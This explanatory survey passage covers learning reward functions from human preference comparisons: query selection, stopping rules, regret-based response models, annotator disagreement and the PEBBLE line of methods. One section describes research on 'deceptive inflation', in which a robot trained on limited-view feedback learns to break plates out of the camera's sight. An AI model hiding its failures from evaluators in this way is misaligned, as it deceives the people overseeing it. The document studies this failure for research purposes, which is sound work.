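Software can search for a good question in two ways. It can *synthesise* one by adjusting the robot's actions until the question's score stops rising, or it can score a *pool* of ready-made pairs of trajectories. Synthesis can produce exactly the contrast needed, but it is slow, and it caused the 45-second waits that annoyed people in the DemPref study. To compare information gain with volume removal, Bıyık and colleagues instead generated 500,000 queries from random actions and computed each trajectory's features in advance, so the software only had to loop through the list to choose a question.

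A pool lacks any behaviour its source lacks, so one built from random actions would hardly ever contain a backflip. Bıyık and colleagues repeated their simulations with synthesised queries on three of the four tasks, and choosing queries by information gain again led to faster learning. They left out the robot arm because it had too many possible actions to search.

Either way, when each question depends on the last answer, the software can't pick question 11 until the person has answered question 10, and twenty annotators can't work at once. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes this trade-off, in which active selection needs fewer answers but takes more computing time and allows less parallel work. The usual remedy is to choose a batch of questions together, collect all the answers and then update the reward model.

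Taking the highest-scoring questions doesn't make a good batch, because they may all ask about the same thing. In the robot example, two questions score 0.88 bits at the start:

- progress of 10 with five bumps, or standing still
- progress of 5 with ten bumps, or standing still

Asking either question twice gives about 0.91 bits, so the repeat adds almost nothing. Asking each question once gives 1.51 bits, close to the 1.58 needed to identify the right candidate among three. A batch method therefore has to balance each question's score against its similarity to the others. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) develops several such methods, designed to need few answers and to generate each query quickly.

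Batches can also offer some protection against mistakes. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses each batch of answers to rule out part of the space of possible rewards, and is meant to tolerate false answers without having to identify them. Unlike the Bayesian methods above, it doesn't assume that errors follow a particular distribution.

Designers don't have to program these rules themselves, because *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh) provides a public library for trying out and comparing active methods.

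### When to stop

The algorithm can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Each question gets a penalty in bits, for example for the time it takes to answer. The algorithm finds the question with the highest information gain minus penalty, and stops if that difference is negative.

Suppose a question for the wheeled robot is worth asking only if it is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits of information. The first question is expected to provide 0.88 bits, so it is worth asking. If the person prefers standing still to five bumps, the probability of (1, −3) rises to 0.993. Only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty remain, so no further question is worth asking. If the person prefers the robot that moves, the other two candidates are about equally likely, and a second question is worth asking.

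Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal when the aim is to maximise total information minus total cost. The proof requires that a list of questions is never worth more than the sum of the questions' individual values. This holds for a list fixed in advance but can fail when later questions depend on earlier answers, because one surprising answer may lead to a much better question. The rule could therefore sometimes stop too early.

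It is harder to decide how many bits of information to subtract as a penalty for the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users and noted when more answers stopped improving the learned weights. They set the penalty so that the rule would stop at about that point, then tested it on 100 other simulated users. They also reduced the penalty for questions whose two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because they expected these to be easier to interpret. On all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point with the highest total information minus penalty, which is the quantity it is designed to maximise. No real people were asked whether the robot had asked too many questions. Someone without simulated users could apply the same idea by stopping when the estimated weights no longer change.

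### Does it pay?

Actively choosing which questions to ask probably speeds up learning when the reward depends on a few hand-chosen features. In driving simulations, Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 method reached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object and reaching with a robot arm. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights and had a synthetic teacher answer with Bradley-Terry noise. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 per run, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. When the teacher could also declare a tie, information gain still led to fewer wrong answers, averaging 1.1 to 1.7 per run compared with 2.0 to 2.8.

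Random questions were only slightly harder to answer than those chosen by information gain, because two clips picked at random usually differ in some visible way. Volume removal therefore made questions harder than random selection did, and most of the ease credited to information gain comes from avoiding that problem.

The researchers then tested both rules on people. The 12 people who found the robot arm's questions easier in the study mentioned earlier were comparing these two rules, and 15 people compared them in simulated driving and tossing. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule each question came from. People also found the information-gain questions easier in the simulations, and they preferred the behaviour that resulted from those answers. The study with the real arm didn't compare the resulting behaviour, because computing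 the arm's best trajectory would have taken too long. Neither group answered randomly chosen questions, so the studies don't show how much better information gain is than random choice with real people.

Bıyık and colleagues cite later research by Habibian and colleagues, which found that easy questions may mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't understood what it has in fact learned.

Myers and colleagues did include randomly timed questions in a study with people. Twenty-two participants supervised a simulated car on a crowded motorway, with five drives for each of three rules for asking questions, and answered questions such as whether to slow down or change lanes. The first rule used the expected value of information. The second asked whenever the car was very uncertain how good its best action was, and the third asked at random moments. The last two always offered the two actions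 that currently looked best.

| Rule | Questions asked | Immediate repeats | Deviation from preferred speed | "Drove in the way I wanted" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.9% | 5.4 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.7 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.3 |

The value-of-information rule did best on every measure. Participants rated it significantly higher than random asking on all five questionnaire items, but significantly higher than the uncertainty rule on only one, which was about asking at the important moments.

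Under the uncertainty rule, most of the car's questions repeated ones it had asked a moment before. If an answer doesn't reduce the uncertainty that triggered the question, the car asks again. The rule also matched people's preferred speed less well than random asking did, although the gap is small relative to the error in the estimates. The experiment used choices between single actions, and the car already had policies for the preferences it might meet, so the result may not carry over to clips and a reward learned from scratch.

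The evidence that active selection helps is weaker for large neural networks. Christiano and colleagues compared choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random on simulated robots and Atari games, and found that using disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. A synthetic teacher answered every query correctly, so errors on difficult questions can't explain the result. One possible explanation is that the networks disagree most about strange behaviour that the agent will soon abandon, while random pairs reflect what it usually does. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues argue more generally that a neural network's many parameters can cancel out the advantage of active selection, though they say this to motivate their own alternative.

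Random choice is also hard to beat when answers are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A rule that halved the number of answers would save about $18 per run, but much of that could go on extra computing and on paying annotators while they wait for their next question. Choosing questions well matters more for one person teaching a robot arm at home, who may give up after 15 questions. For a large network with paid annotators, random pairs are the sensible baseline. Some random pairs are worth including even when a rule chooses the rest, because accuracy on the questions the rule chooses is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

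## How people actually answer

According to the standard response model, people add up the rewards in each clip and pick the clip with the higher total, with errors that follow a logistic curve. Experiments with people cast the most doubt on the idea that they add up rewards. Viewers also care where a clip starts and where it seems to be heading. They disagree with each other and can judge only what they see.

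### Scores and decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip contains no collision, so it has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still prefer the second, because the car does the best it can from a bad position.

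They propose replacing partial return with *regret*. Let V(s) be the highest expected return the agent could still get from state s. Let Q(s, a) be its expected return if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is

sum over its steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Each term is zero if the agent takes a best action and positive if it doesn't. The response model keeps the logistic curve, but the segment with the lower regret is now more likely to win:

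P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

If the environment has no randomness, the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel out, leaving

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Suppose a crash costs 10, a scrape costs 2 and nothing else matters.

| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
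| Scraping clear | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The car heading for the wall has an 88% chance of being preferred under partial return, but less than a 0.01% chance under regret.

The two models also differ on many tasks that involve no danger. If the agent gets a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches a goal, two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2. The moves towards the goal have a regret of 0, but the moves away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

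*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) also considers a measure closely related to regret, the *change in expected return*, which is partial return + V(end) − V(start). Without randomness, this is regret with the sign reversed. With randomness, it also includes the effect of luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in 1,000 chance of paying 100. Buying it has a regret of 0.9 whether or not it wins, because it was a poor decision either way. The change in expected return is 99 if the ticket wins and −1 if it loses.

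### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 cells. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the episode. The researchers taught these rules to people recruited online, presenting the rewards as sums of money, and let them practise driving the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long.

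The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor results on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The researchers knew the true reward, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which of the two better predicted people's answers. For each model, they fitted only the scale of the rewards, then measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. The last column of the table shows this loss as the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the person's actual answer.

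| Response model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, clip and end | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well. This is partly because the researchers chose many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree. These pairs distinguish the models well, but the gap between the models could be smaller on ordinary clips. People could also answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

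The model in the bottom row of the table has separate weights for V(start), partial return and V(end). These weights are −1, 1 and 1 under regret, and 0, 1 and 0 under partial return. The best-fitting weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave almost as much weight to what lay ahead after the clip as to what happened in it, but they adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as regret does.

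To guard against careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random. When Knox and colleagues fitted the share of random answers to the data, allowing for them didn't improve predictions at all. But they had already excluded the people most likely to click carelessly, so the assumption may still be useful for unfiltered answers.

#### What it did to the driving

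The researchers next used each response model to learn a reward from the answers, without using the true reward, and calculated the best policy for each learned reward. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model nearly always did slightly better. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

After collecting 1,437 answers for this comparison, the team gathered a second batch solely to improve the partial return model. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, partial return scored −12.7 with the first batch alone, while regret scored 0.999. Partial return improved because the second batch added pairs in which one clip ends early. Without those pairs, the answers can't determine the constant in the reward for each step, and if a move appears to earn money instead of costing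 it, the best policy is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues also prove that regret doesn't have this weakness, at least with unlimited answers.

These results come from one small game with a simple reward and no randomness. The researchers had also taught participants the reward, whereas someone judging a backflip must rely on their own idea of a good one. Clip length also matters. In simulations with error-free answers, the two models performed about equally well once clips were 20 steps long, probably because longer clips show more of the consequences. Christiano and colleagues' robot clips were often at least that long.

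Regret also assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. The researchers made the best route hard to work out from most positions, and regret still did better. But some mistakes in their task were obvious, such as hitting a sheep, and mistakes may be harder to recognise in other tasks. A beginner watching chess, for example, may not know which move was the mistake.

The main practical difficulty with the regret model is computation. Calculating regret under a candidate reward function requires finding the best possible behaviour under that function, and the candidate changes at every step of the fitting. Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance, each of them best for some randomly generated reward, and recorded how much of each reward feature every policy would collect from each state. They could then estimate V(s) for any candidate by checking which of the 70 would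 do best. This is feasible on a grid, but much harder for an Atari game, where a single policy can take many hours to train. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method from Hejna and colleagues, avoids the problem by assuming regret and learning the policy directly from the answers, without a reward function.

### Why the wrong model often works

Many systems that assume partial return work well, which may seem surprising if people answer by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation.

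Software that assumes partial return fits a number to each step so that the totals explain people's answers. If those answers come from regret, the numbers are approximately Q(s, a) − V(s), the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The software then gives these numbers to the agent as if they were rewards.

Using advantages as rewards does surprisingly little harm. Suppose a robot in a corridor gets a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches the exit. A move towards the exit has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2 because the robot wastes that move and needs another to get back. If these advantages are used as rewards, the highest total the robot can get is 0, by always moving towards the exit, so the best policy does not change. Learning also becomes easier because each reward immediately shows whether the move was right.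 In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward.

The danger comes from the undetermined constant c. With c added to every number, one move forward and one move back together earn c + (c − 2). If c is greater than 1, this sum is positive, and the robot can earn unlimited reward by pacing back and forth without ever leaving. If c is too low, an agent with a task that should never end, such as patrolling a building, may stop at the first opportunity.

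To measure this effect, Knox and colleagues compared two agents on 90 small grids. One treated the learned numbers as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest number in each state. Their performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from the sign of the best available loop's total and whether the task should end.

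Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem with c and needs no further reinforcement learning. But it is a mistake if people answered by partial return, because the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to a bad state. A compromise is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each extra step. In the simulations, this moved the score of the best action in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. These tests show only what happens if people answer by regret, because all the answers came from a program that used regret.

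Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers typically train a chatbot to maximise the learned score of its next reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good reply could make the later conversation worse. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply makes sense.

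### When viewers expect the wrong thing

The regret model uses the real V and Q, so it assumes that viewers understand the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example where they don't. A robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible, and each move carries a small penalty. One clip shows a single move to the left edge, and the other shows two moves in a different direction. A viewer who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the first clip. Software that uses the real layout, and assumes the viewer knows it, can explain this preference only by giving the left edge a large reward.

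Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

partial return + the viewer's own estimate of the return after the clip ends

The viewer's estimate can be wrong. The software learns the reward function and the viewer's estimates together from the same answers, and the mistaken belief about the left edge ends up in the estimates. The agent then trains on the reward function alone, in the real environment. In chess, for example, viewers may favour clips in which a player captures the queen. The software can attribute this to their belief that capturing the queen helps the player win, and learn a reward for winning only.

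Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if people prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The proof also assumes people believe a clip's effects eventually wear off, which is reasonable for a robot that can try again but odd for a fatal crash. The method also recovers a suitable reward if people use plain partial return, because the estimates can then be zero everywhere.

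This flexibility requires learning a second function from the same answers. The evidence so far consists of proofs and computational tests. The delivery data provide a hint about people. Bootstrapped return gives the starting position a weight of 0 and regret gives it −1, and the fitted weight of −0.53 is about halfway between. Knox and colleagues also tested a version of bootstrapped return that used the correct values instead of people's estimates. Regret led to near-optimal driving at least as often at every amount of data.

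### Changing the person instead of the model

Another approach is to keep a convenient response model and get people to answer as it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in their 2025 paper. The table gives the percentage of answers that each model predicts correctly if people always choose the clip that the model scores as better. The researchers did not push the control groups towards either model.

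| Intervention | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training in another game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen but were not told to use it. This changed their answers substantially, and the rewards learned from those answers were better. But calculating the return or regret requires the true reward, so the experiment only demonstrates that people can be influenced.

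Ten people learned to calculate regret and another ten learned to calculate partial return. Each group practised using its quantity to compare clips, with feedback. Both groups followed their training, but only regret training led to better learned rewards. Partial return training didn't, partly because the randomly generated clips included too few useful pairs in which one clip ended early. When the researchers added 50 synthetic answers about such pairs, the results improved.

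The training is useful in practice only if people can apply it to a task whose reward nobody has written down. The researchers therefore trained people on the delivery game and then asked them about a spaceship game with different rewards. Partial return training carried over to the spaceship game, but regret training made no significant difference.

The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired. Its members reported more difficulty focusing than the partial return group, though their average was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2. They also felt less able to calculate the number they had learned. Another possible explanation is that there was little room for improvement, because regret already predicted 73% of the control group's answers and no intervention in the table raised that figure above 76%. The regret group's answers still produced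 near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did. With ten people in each group, this result is hard to interpret.

Rewording the question can change how people choose between paths. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted their answers, although the learned rewards improved somewhat. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to use the change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards regret instead. Rewording takes little effort, but its effects need testing on each task.

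People who received training took about twice as long to finish the study as people who received none. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, mostly because they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention.

After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. This fits the other evidence that regret is closer to how people naturally judge clips. Training people to use partial return also means asking them to give answers they often disagree with.

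The intention is to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. In these experiments, the researchers could check the result against the reward they had taught participants. They couldn't do this on a real task, where answers that fit the response model better could still reflect what people want less accurately. Even without intervention, people's answers may not be neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

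### Synthetic teachers that make mistakes

Most experiments on new methods use synthetic teachers, because asking people every time would be too slow. But people make mistakes, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark whose synthetic teachers have a range of faults. It measures how well a method learns and how well it copes with those faults.

The benchmark's teacher, whose rationality coefficient and random flips came up earlier, has two further faults, according to Abdelkareem and colleagues. It compares weighted totals instead of partial returns:

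γ^(T−0) r₀ + γ^(T−1) r₁ + … + γ⁰ r_T

T is the number of the last step. If γ is less than 1, later steps count for more. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a ten-step clip counts only 39% as much as the last, so a clip that opens with a fall scores higher than one that ends with the same fall. The teacher also skips queries in which the clips' total reward is below a threshold, as a person might if neither clip showed anything worth judging.

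People obviously have similar faults, but the teacher still scores only what happens inside the clip. Apart from random errors, it would prefer the car heading for the wall to the one that scrapes clear. Changing γ wouldn't alter this, because γ only affects how much the teacher favours recent steps, not whether it considers what comes next.

The random flips are also easier to handle than many human mistakes, because collecting more answers averages them out. A person who has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake on every similar pair, and the number of people who failed the delivery game's comprehension test suggests that misunderstandings can be common. Good results with B-Pref's teachers therefore suggest that a method can cope with carelessness, but are little evidence that it can cope with misunderstanding. A teacher that answers by regret, using mistaken beliefs about the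 environment, would be a harder test. To build one, researchers would have to calculate the best behaviour in the environment as the teacher imagines it.

### When annotators disagree

Systems that collect thousands of answers usually pool them from many people. Knox and colleagues also did this, though they describe the assumption that different people's preferences can simply be combined as convenient but flawed. Everyone in their game had learned the same reward, so participants had less to disagree about than people do on most real tasks.

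Suppose a delivery robot can pass pedestrians quickly or slowly, and annotators compare a clip of each. For 60% of annotators, the reward for passing quickly is 2 higher than for passing slowly. The other 40% find it frightening, and for them the reward is 10 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses the fast clip 88% of the time and the second group almost never does, so the fast clip wins 53% of all comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these answers would rate passing quickly about 0.1 higher, even though its reward is 2.8 lower on average across all annotators. The frightened group's stronger feelings barely affect the result, because the most an annotator can do is choose the slow clip every time.

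Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooling answers in the standard way ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins against the others. The result can depend on which other options are in the pool, even ones that nobody ranks first. Suppose 60% of people rank the robot's options as fast, slow, stop, the other 40% rank them as slow, stop, fast, and nobody makes mistakes. If people compare only fast and slow, fast wins 60% of the time. If the pool also includes clips of the robot stopping, with every pair shown equally often, fast still wins 60% of its comparisons, but slow now wins 70%, because it beats fast 40% of the time and always beats stop. Slow therefore ranks above fast.

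This also gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. If everyone in the majority pretended to prefer stopping to driving slowly, slow would win only 40% of its comparisons and fast would rank first again.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data, such as who gave the answer, affects the judgement. The designer can then train the agent to do well on a low percentile of the distribution, which steers it away from behaviour that some people strongly dislike. They tested this on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and it made the chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

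A distribution shows that people disagree, but not who gave which answer. Training on a low percentile also gives a minority something close to a veto, which may be right when a behaviour frightens pedestrians but wrong when the disagreement is a matter of taste. Designers can instead record who gave each answer and learn a separate reward for each person or group. They then need enough answers from each one, and they still have to decide whose reward the robot should follow.

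### When the viewer misses something

In an earlier example, a gripper appeared to hold an object but had only moved between the object and the camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues study this kind of problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that viewers choose according to the return they expect, given what they could see.

Suppose a kitchen robot gets a reward of 2 for putting a plate away and −2 for breaking it. It can take the plate behind a counter, out of the camera's view, which subtracts 0.5 from its return, or put the plate away in full view by a longer route, which subtracts 1. When the robot comes back from behind the counter without the plate, the viewer assumes a 75% chance that it put the plate away and a 25% chance that it broke it. The expected return of the hidden route is then 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−2.5) = 0.5.

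| What the robot does | True return | Return the viewer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the plate in view | −2 | −2 |
| Breaks it behind the counter | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Puts it away behind the counter | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Puts it away in view | 1 | 1 |

A viewer who could see everything would choose the hidden breakage over the visible one only 38% of the time, but a viewer with the camera's limited view chooses it 92% of the time. Training on the limited-view answers will teach a clumsy robot to break plates out of sight, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. The viewer with the limited view also prefers the robot to put the plate away in view, by 62% to 38%, although the hidden trip has a higher true return. The robot therefore learns to take a longer route to make its success visible, which they call *overjustification*.

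The viewer's suspicion helps less than we might expect, because the agent benefits from hiding a breakage as long as the viewer thinks that more than one in eight of these trips end well.

The most direct remedy is to show people more, for example with a second camera, at the cost of extra equipment and viewing time. Lang and colleagues also consider software that takes into account what the viewer could see and believed. In the example, the software would know that the viewer's 0.5 is an average over two outcomes:

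0.75 × (return if put away) + 0.25 × (return if broken) = 0.5

Many pairs of returns satisfy this equation. One pair assigns 0.5 to both outcomes, which would make breaking plates harmless. The visible breakage can show which pair is right only if the software may assume that a broken plate is equally bad on both sides of the counter. Lang and colleagues prove that this approach determines the return up to a constant in some environments, but that in others the ambiguity remains no matter how many answers people give.

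The software also needs an accurate model of the viewer's beliefs. Suppose it uses the correct value of −2.5 for a hidden breakage, but its model wrongly has the viewer giving each outcome a 50% chance. To fit the same rating of 0.5, it would have to assign a value of 3.5 to putting the plate away behind the counter, more than twice the true return.

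## Training the agent on the learned reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward function stays the same throughout training. But a reward model changes each time the software refits it to new answers, so an agent may spend hours learning behaviour that the next version scores poorly.

How much a changing reward model affects training depends on the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest runs and then discard them, so rewards from an outdated model soon disappear. For the robots, the only setting they adjusted was a bonus for varied actions, because an agent that keeps repeating the same behaviour may never discover that something else now earns more reward. For the Atari games, they fitted the reward model to people's answers about random play before the agent began to learn. This reduced the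 risk that the agent would learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model and could never unlearn it.

Off-policy algorithms need much less experience, because they keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. But the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model for the wheeled robot has weights of (1, 0) for progress and bumps, and later answers change them to (1, −3). A step with one unit of progress and one bump earned 1 when the robot took it, but should now earn −2. If the buffer still lists it as 1, the robot will keep learning to ignore bumps. The software therefore has to rescore old steps with the current model.

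Rescoring doesn't help with behaviour that nobody has rated. As the agent improves, its runs look less and less like the clips people judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano's team tested the full loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People answered 700 queries for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took 30 minutes to five hours per task. For comparison, the team trained agents with a synthetic teacher and with the true reward.

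On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. The exception was the Ant task, where agents did clearly better with human answers, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is higher for behaviour that usually leads to success, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner.

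The games were harder. With synthetic answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came near it on Seaquest and Qbert. They never matched it on SpaceInvaders or on Breakout, where they scored about 20, or 50 with enough answers. On most games, human answers did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers suspect that human answers were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked uneven hours, which concentrated the answers on narrow parts of the game.

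Qbert was the clearest failure with human answers, since the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

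The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function, answering the queries themselves. Besides the backflip, they taught the simulated robot Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 answers in under an hour. With about 1,300 answers, they taught an agent playing Enduro to keep its car level with other cars for much of the episode, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

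These results have several weaknesses. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games, so small differences between the two could be luck. Contractors were supposed to answer all the benchmark queries, but time ran short and one of the researchers answered them for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The contractors also had written rules for each task. For Hopper, the first priority was moving to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. The benchmarks therefore show that people can pass on a goal that somebody has already put into words. The backflip is closer to the intended use, but people judged its quality only by watching it.

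### Why the answers have to keep coming

In another test, Christiano's team asked a synthetic teacher all the questions at the start of training. The agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier, for example, the agent had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

The researchers attribute this to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward. Early clips of Pong mostly show an agent missing the ball, so they contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little about how to win a point. Once the agent can return every shot, a model trained on those clips gives it no reason to try anything else. People's answers about clips of the rallies would have given it that reason.

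### Getting more from each answer

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, addressed two sources of waste in the 2017 method: on-policy training discards experience, and the first questions compare one clip of flailing with another. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a task. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of the distance to that state's k-th nearest neighbour among the states in the buffer, so unfamiliar states pay more.
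2. Software picks pairs of clips, and a person or synthetic teacher compares them.
3. The software refits an ensemble of three reward models to the answers.
4. It rescores every step in the replay buffer.
5. An off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic trains the agent until the next round of questions, when the process returns to step 2.

With 1,400 synthetic answers, PEBBLE performed as well on three walking and running tasks as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did worse than the same method trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched an agent trained on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks. When Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE's parts separately on a four-legged robot, rescoring the buffer improved performance substantially, and exploring first improved it further.

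The researchers then answered queries themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 answers and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. The backflip had taken 900 answers in 2017, but nobody compared the two flips, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction is real. The researchers also found that a benchmark's hand-written reward gave top scores to a two-legged robot walking on one leg. They used 200 answers to teach it to walk on both legs.

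#### PEBBLE's successors

Later methods mostly keep this loop and change part of it. *SURF* (2022) uses the reward model's predictions as extra answers when their confidence is high enough, and trains on altered copies of the clips. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes several others, including QPA, which selects questions relevant to the current policy, and RIME, which filters out answers that are probably wrong. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for exploring where the reward models are uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates predict people's preferences.

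*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects clips in which the robot arm moves a lot and in different directions. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states that are common in preferred clips but rare in its own experience. The table gives success rates in percent. Each simulated task used 250 or 1,000 synthetic answers. For the real robot arm, the researchers trained policies in an adjusted simulator, then tried the policy from each method's best run 20 times on the arm.

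| Method | Six simulated tasks | Opening a real door | Opening a real box | Closing a real box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| QPA | 53 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| RUNE | 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| RUNE with MRN | 70 | 40 | 55 | 35 |
| SENIOR with MRN | 97 | 85 | 90 | 60 |

SENIOR's lead is large, but making 10% of the answers wrong reduced its performance sharply. The method is also meant to produce pairs that people find easy to compare. Every pair is easy for a synthetic teacher, so these experiments can't test whether that works. If it does, SENIOR could be more useful with real people than the table suggests.

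Another way to save answers is to start with a rough reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use

reward = initial guess + learned correction

and fit only the correction to the answers. The guess can be a hand-written formula, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. All three versions beat PEBBLE on simulated tasks with a synthetic teacher. Keeping the guess fixed seems to matter. On a button-pressing task, refitting a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while adding a correction to the same reward reached 100%.

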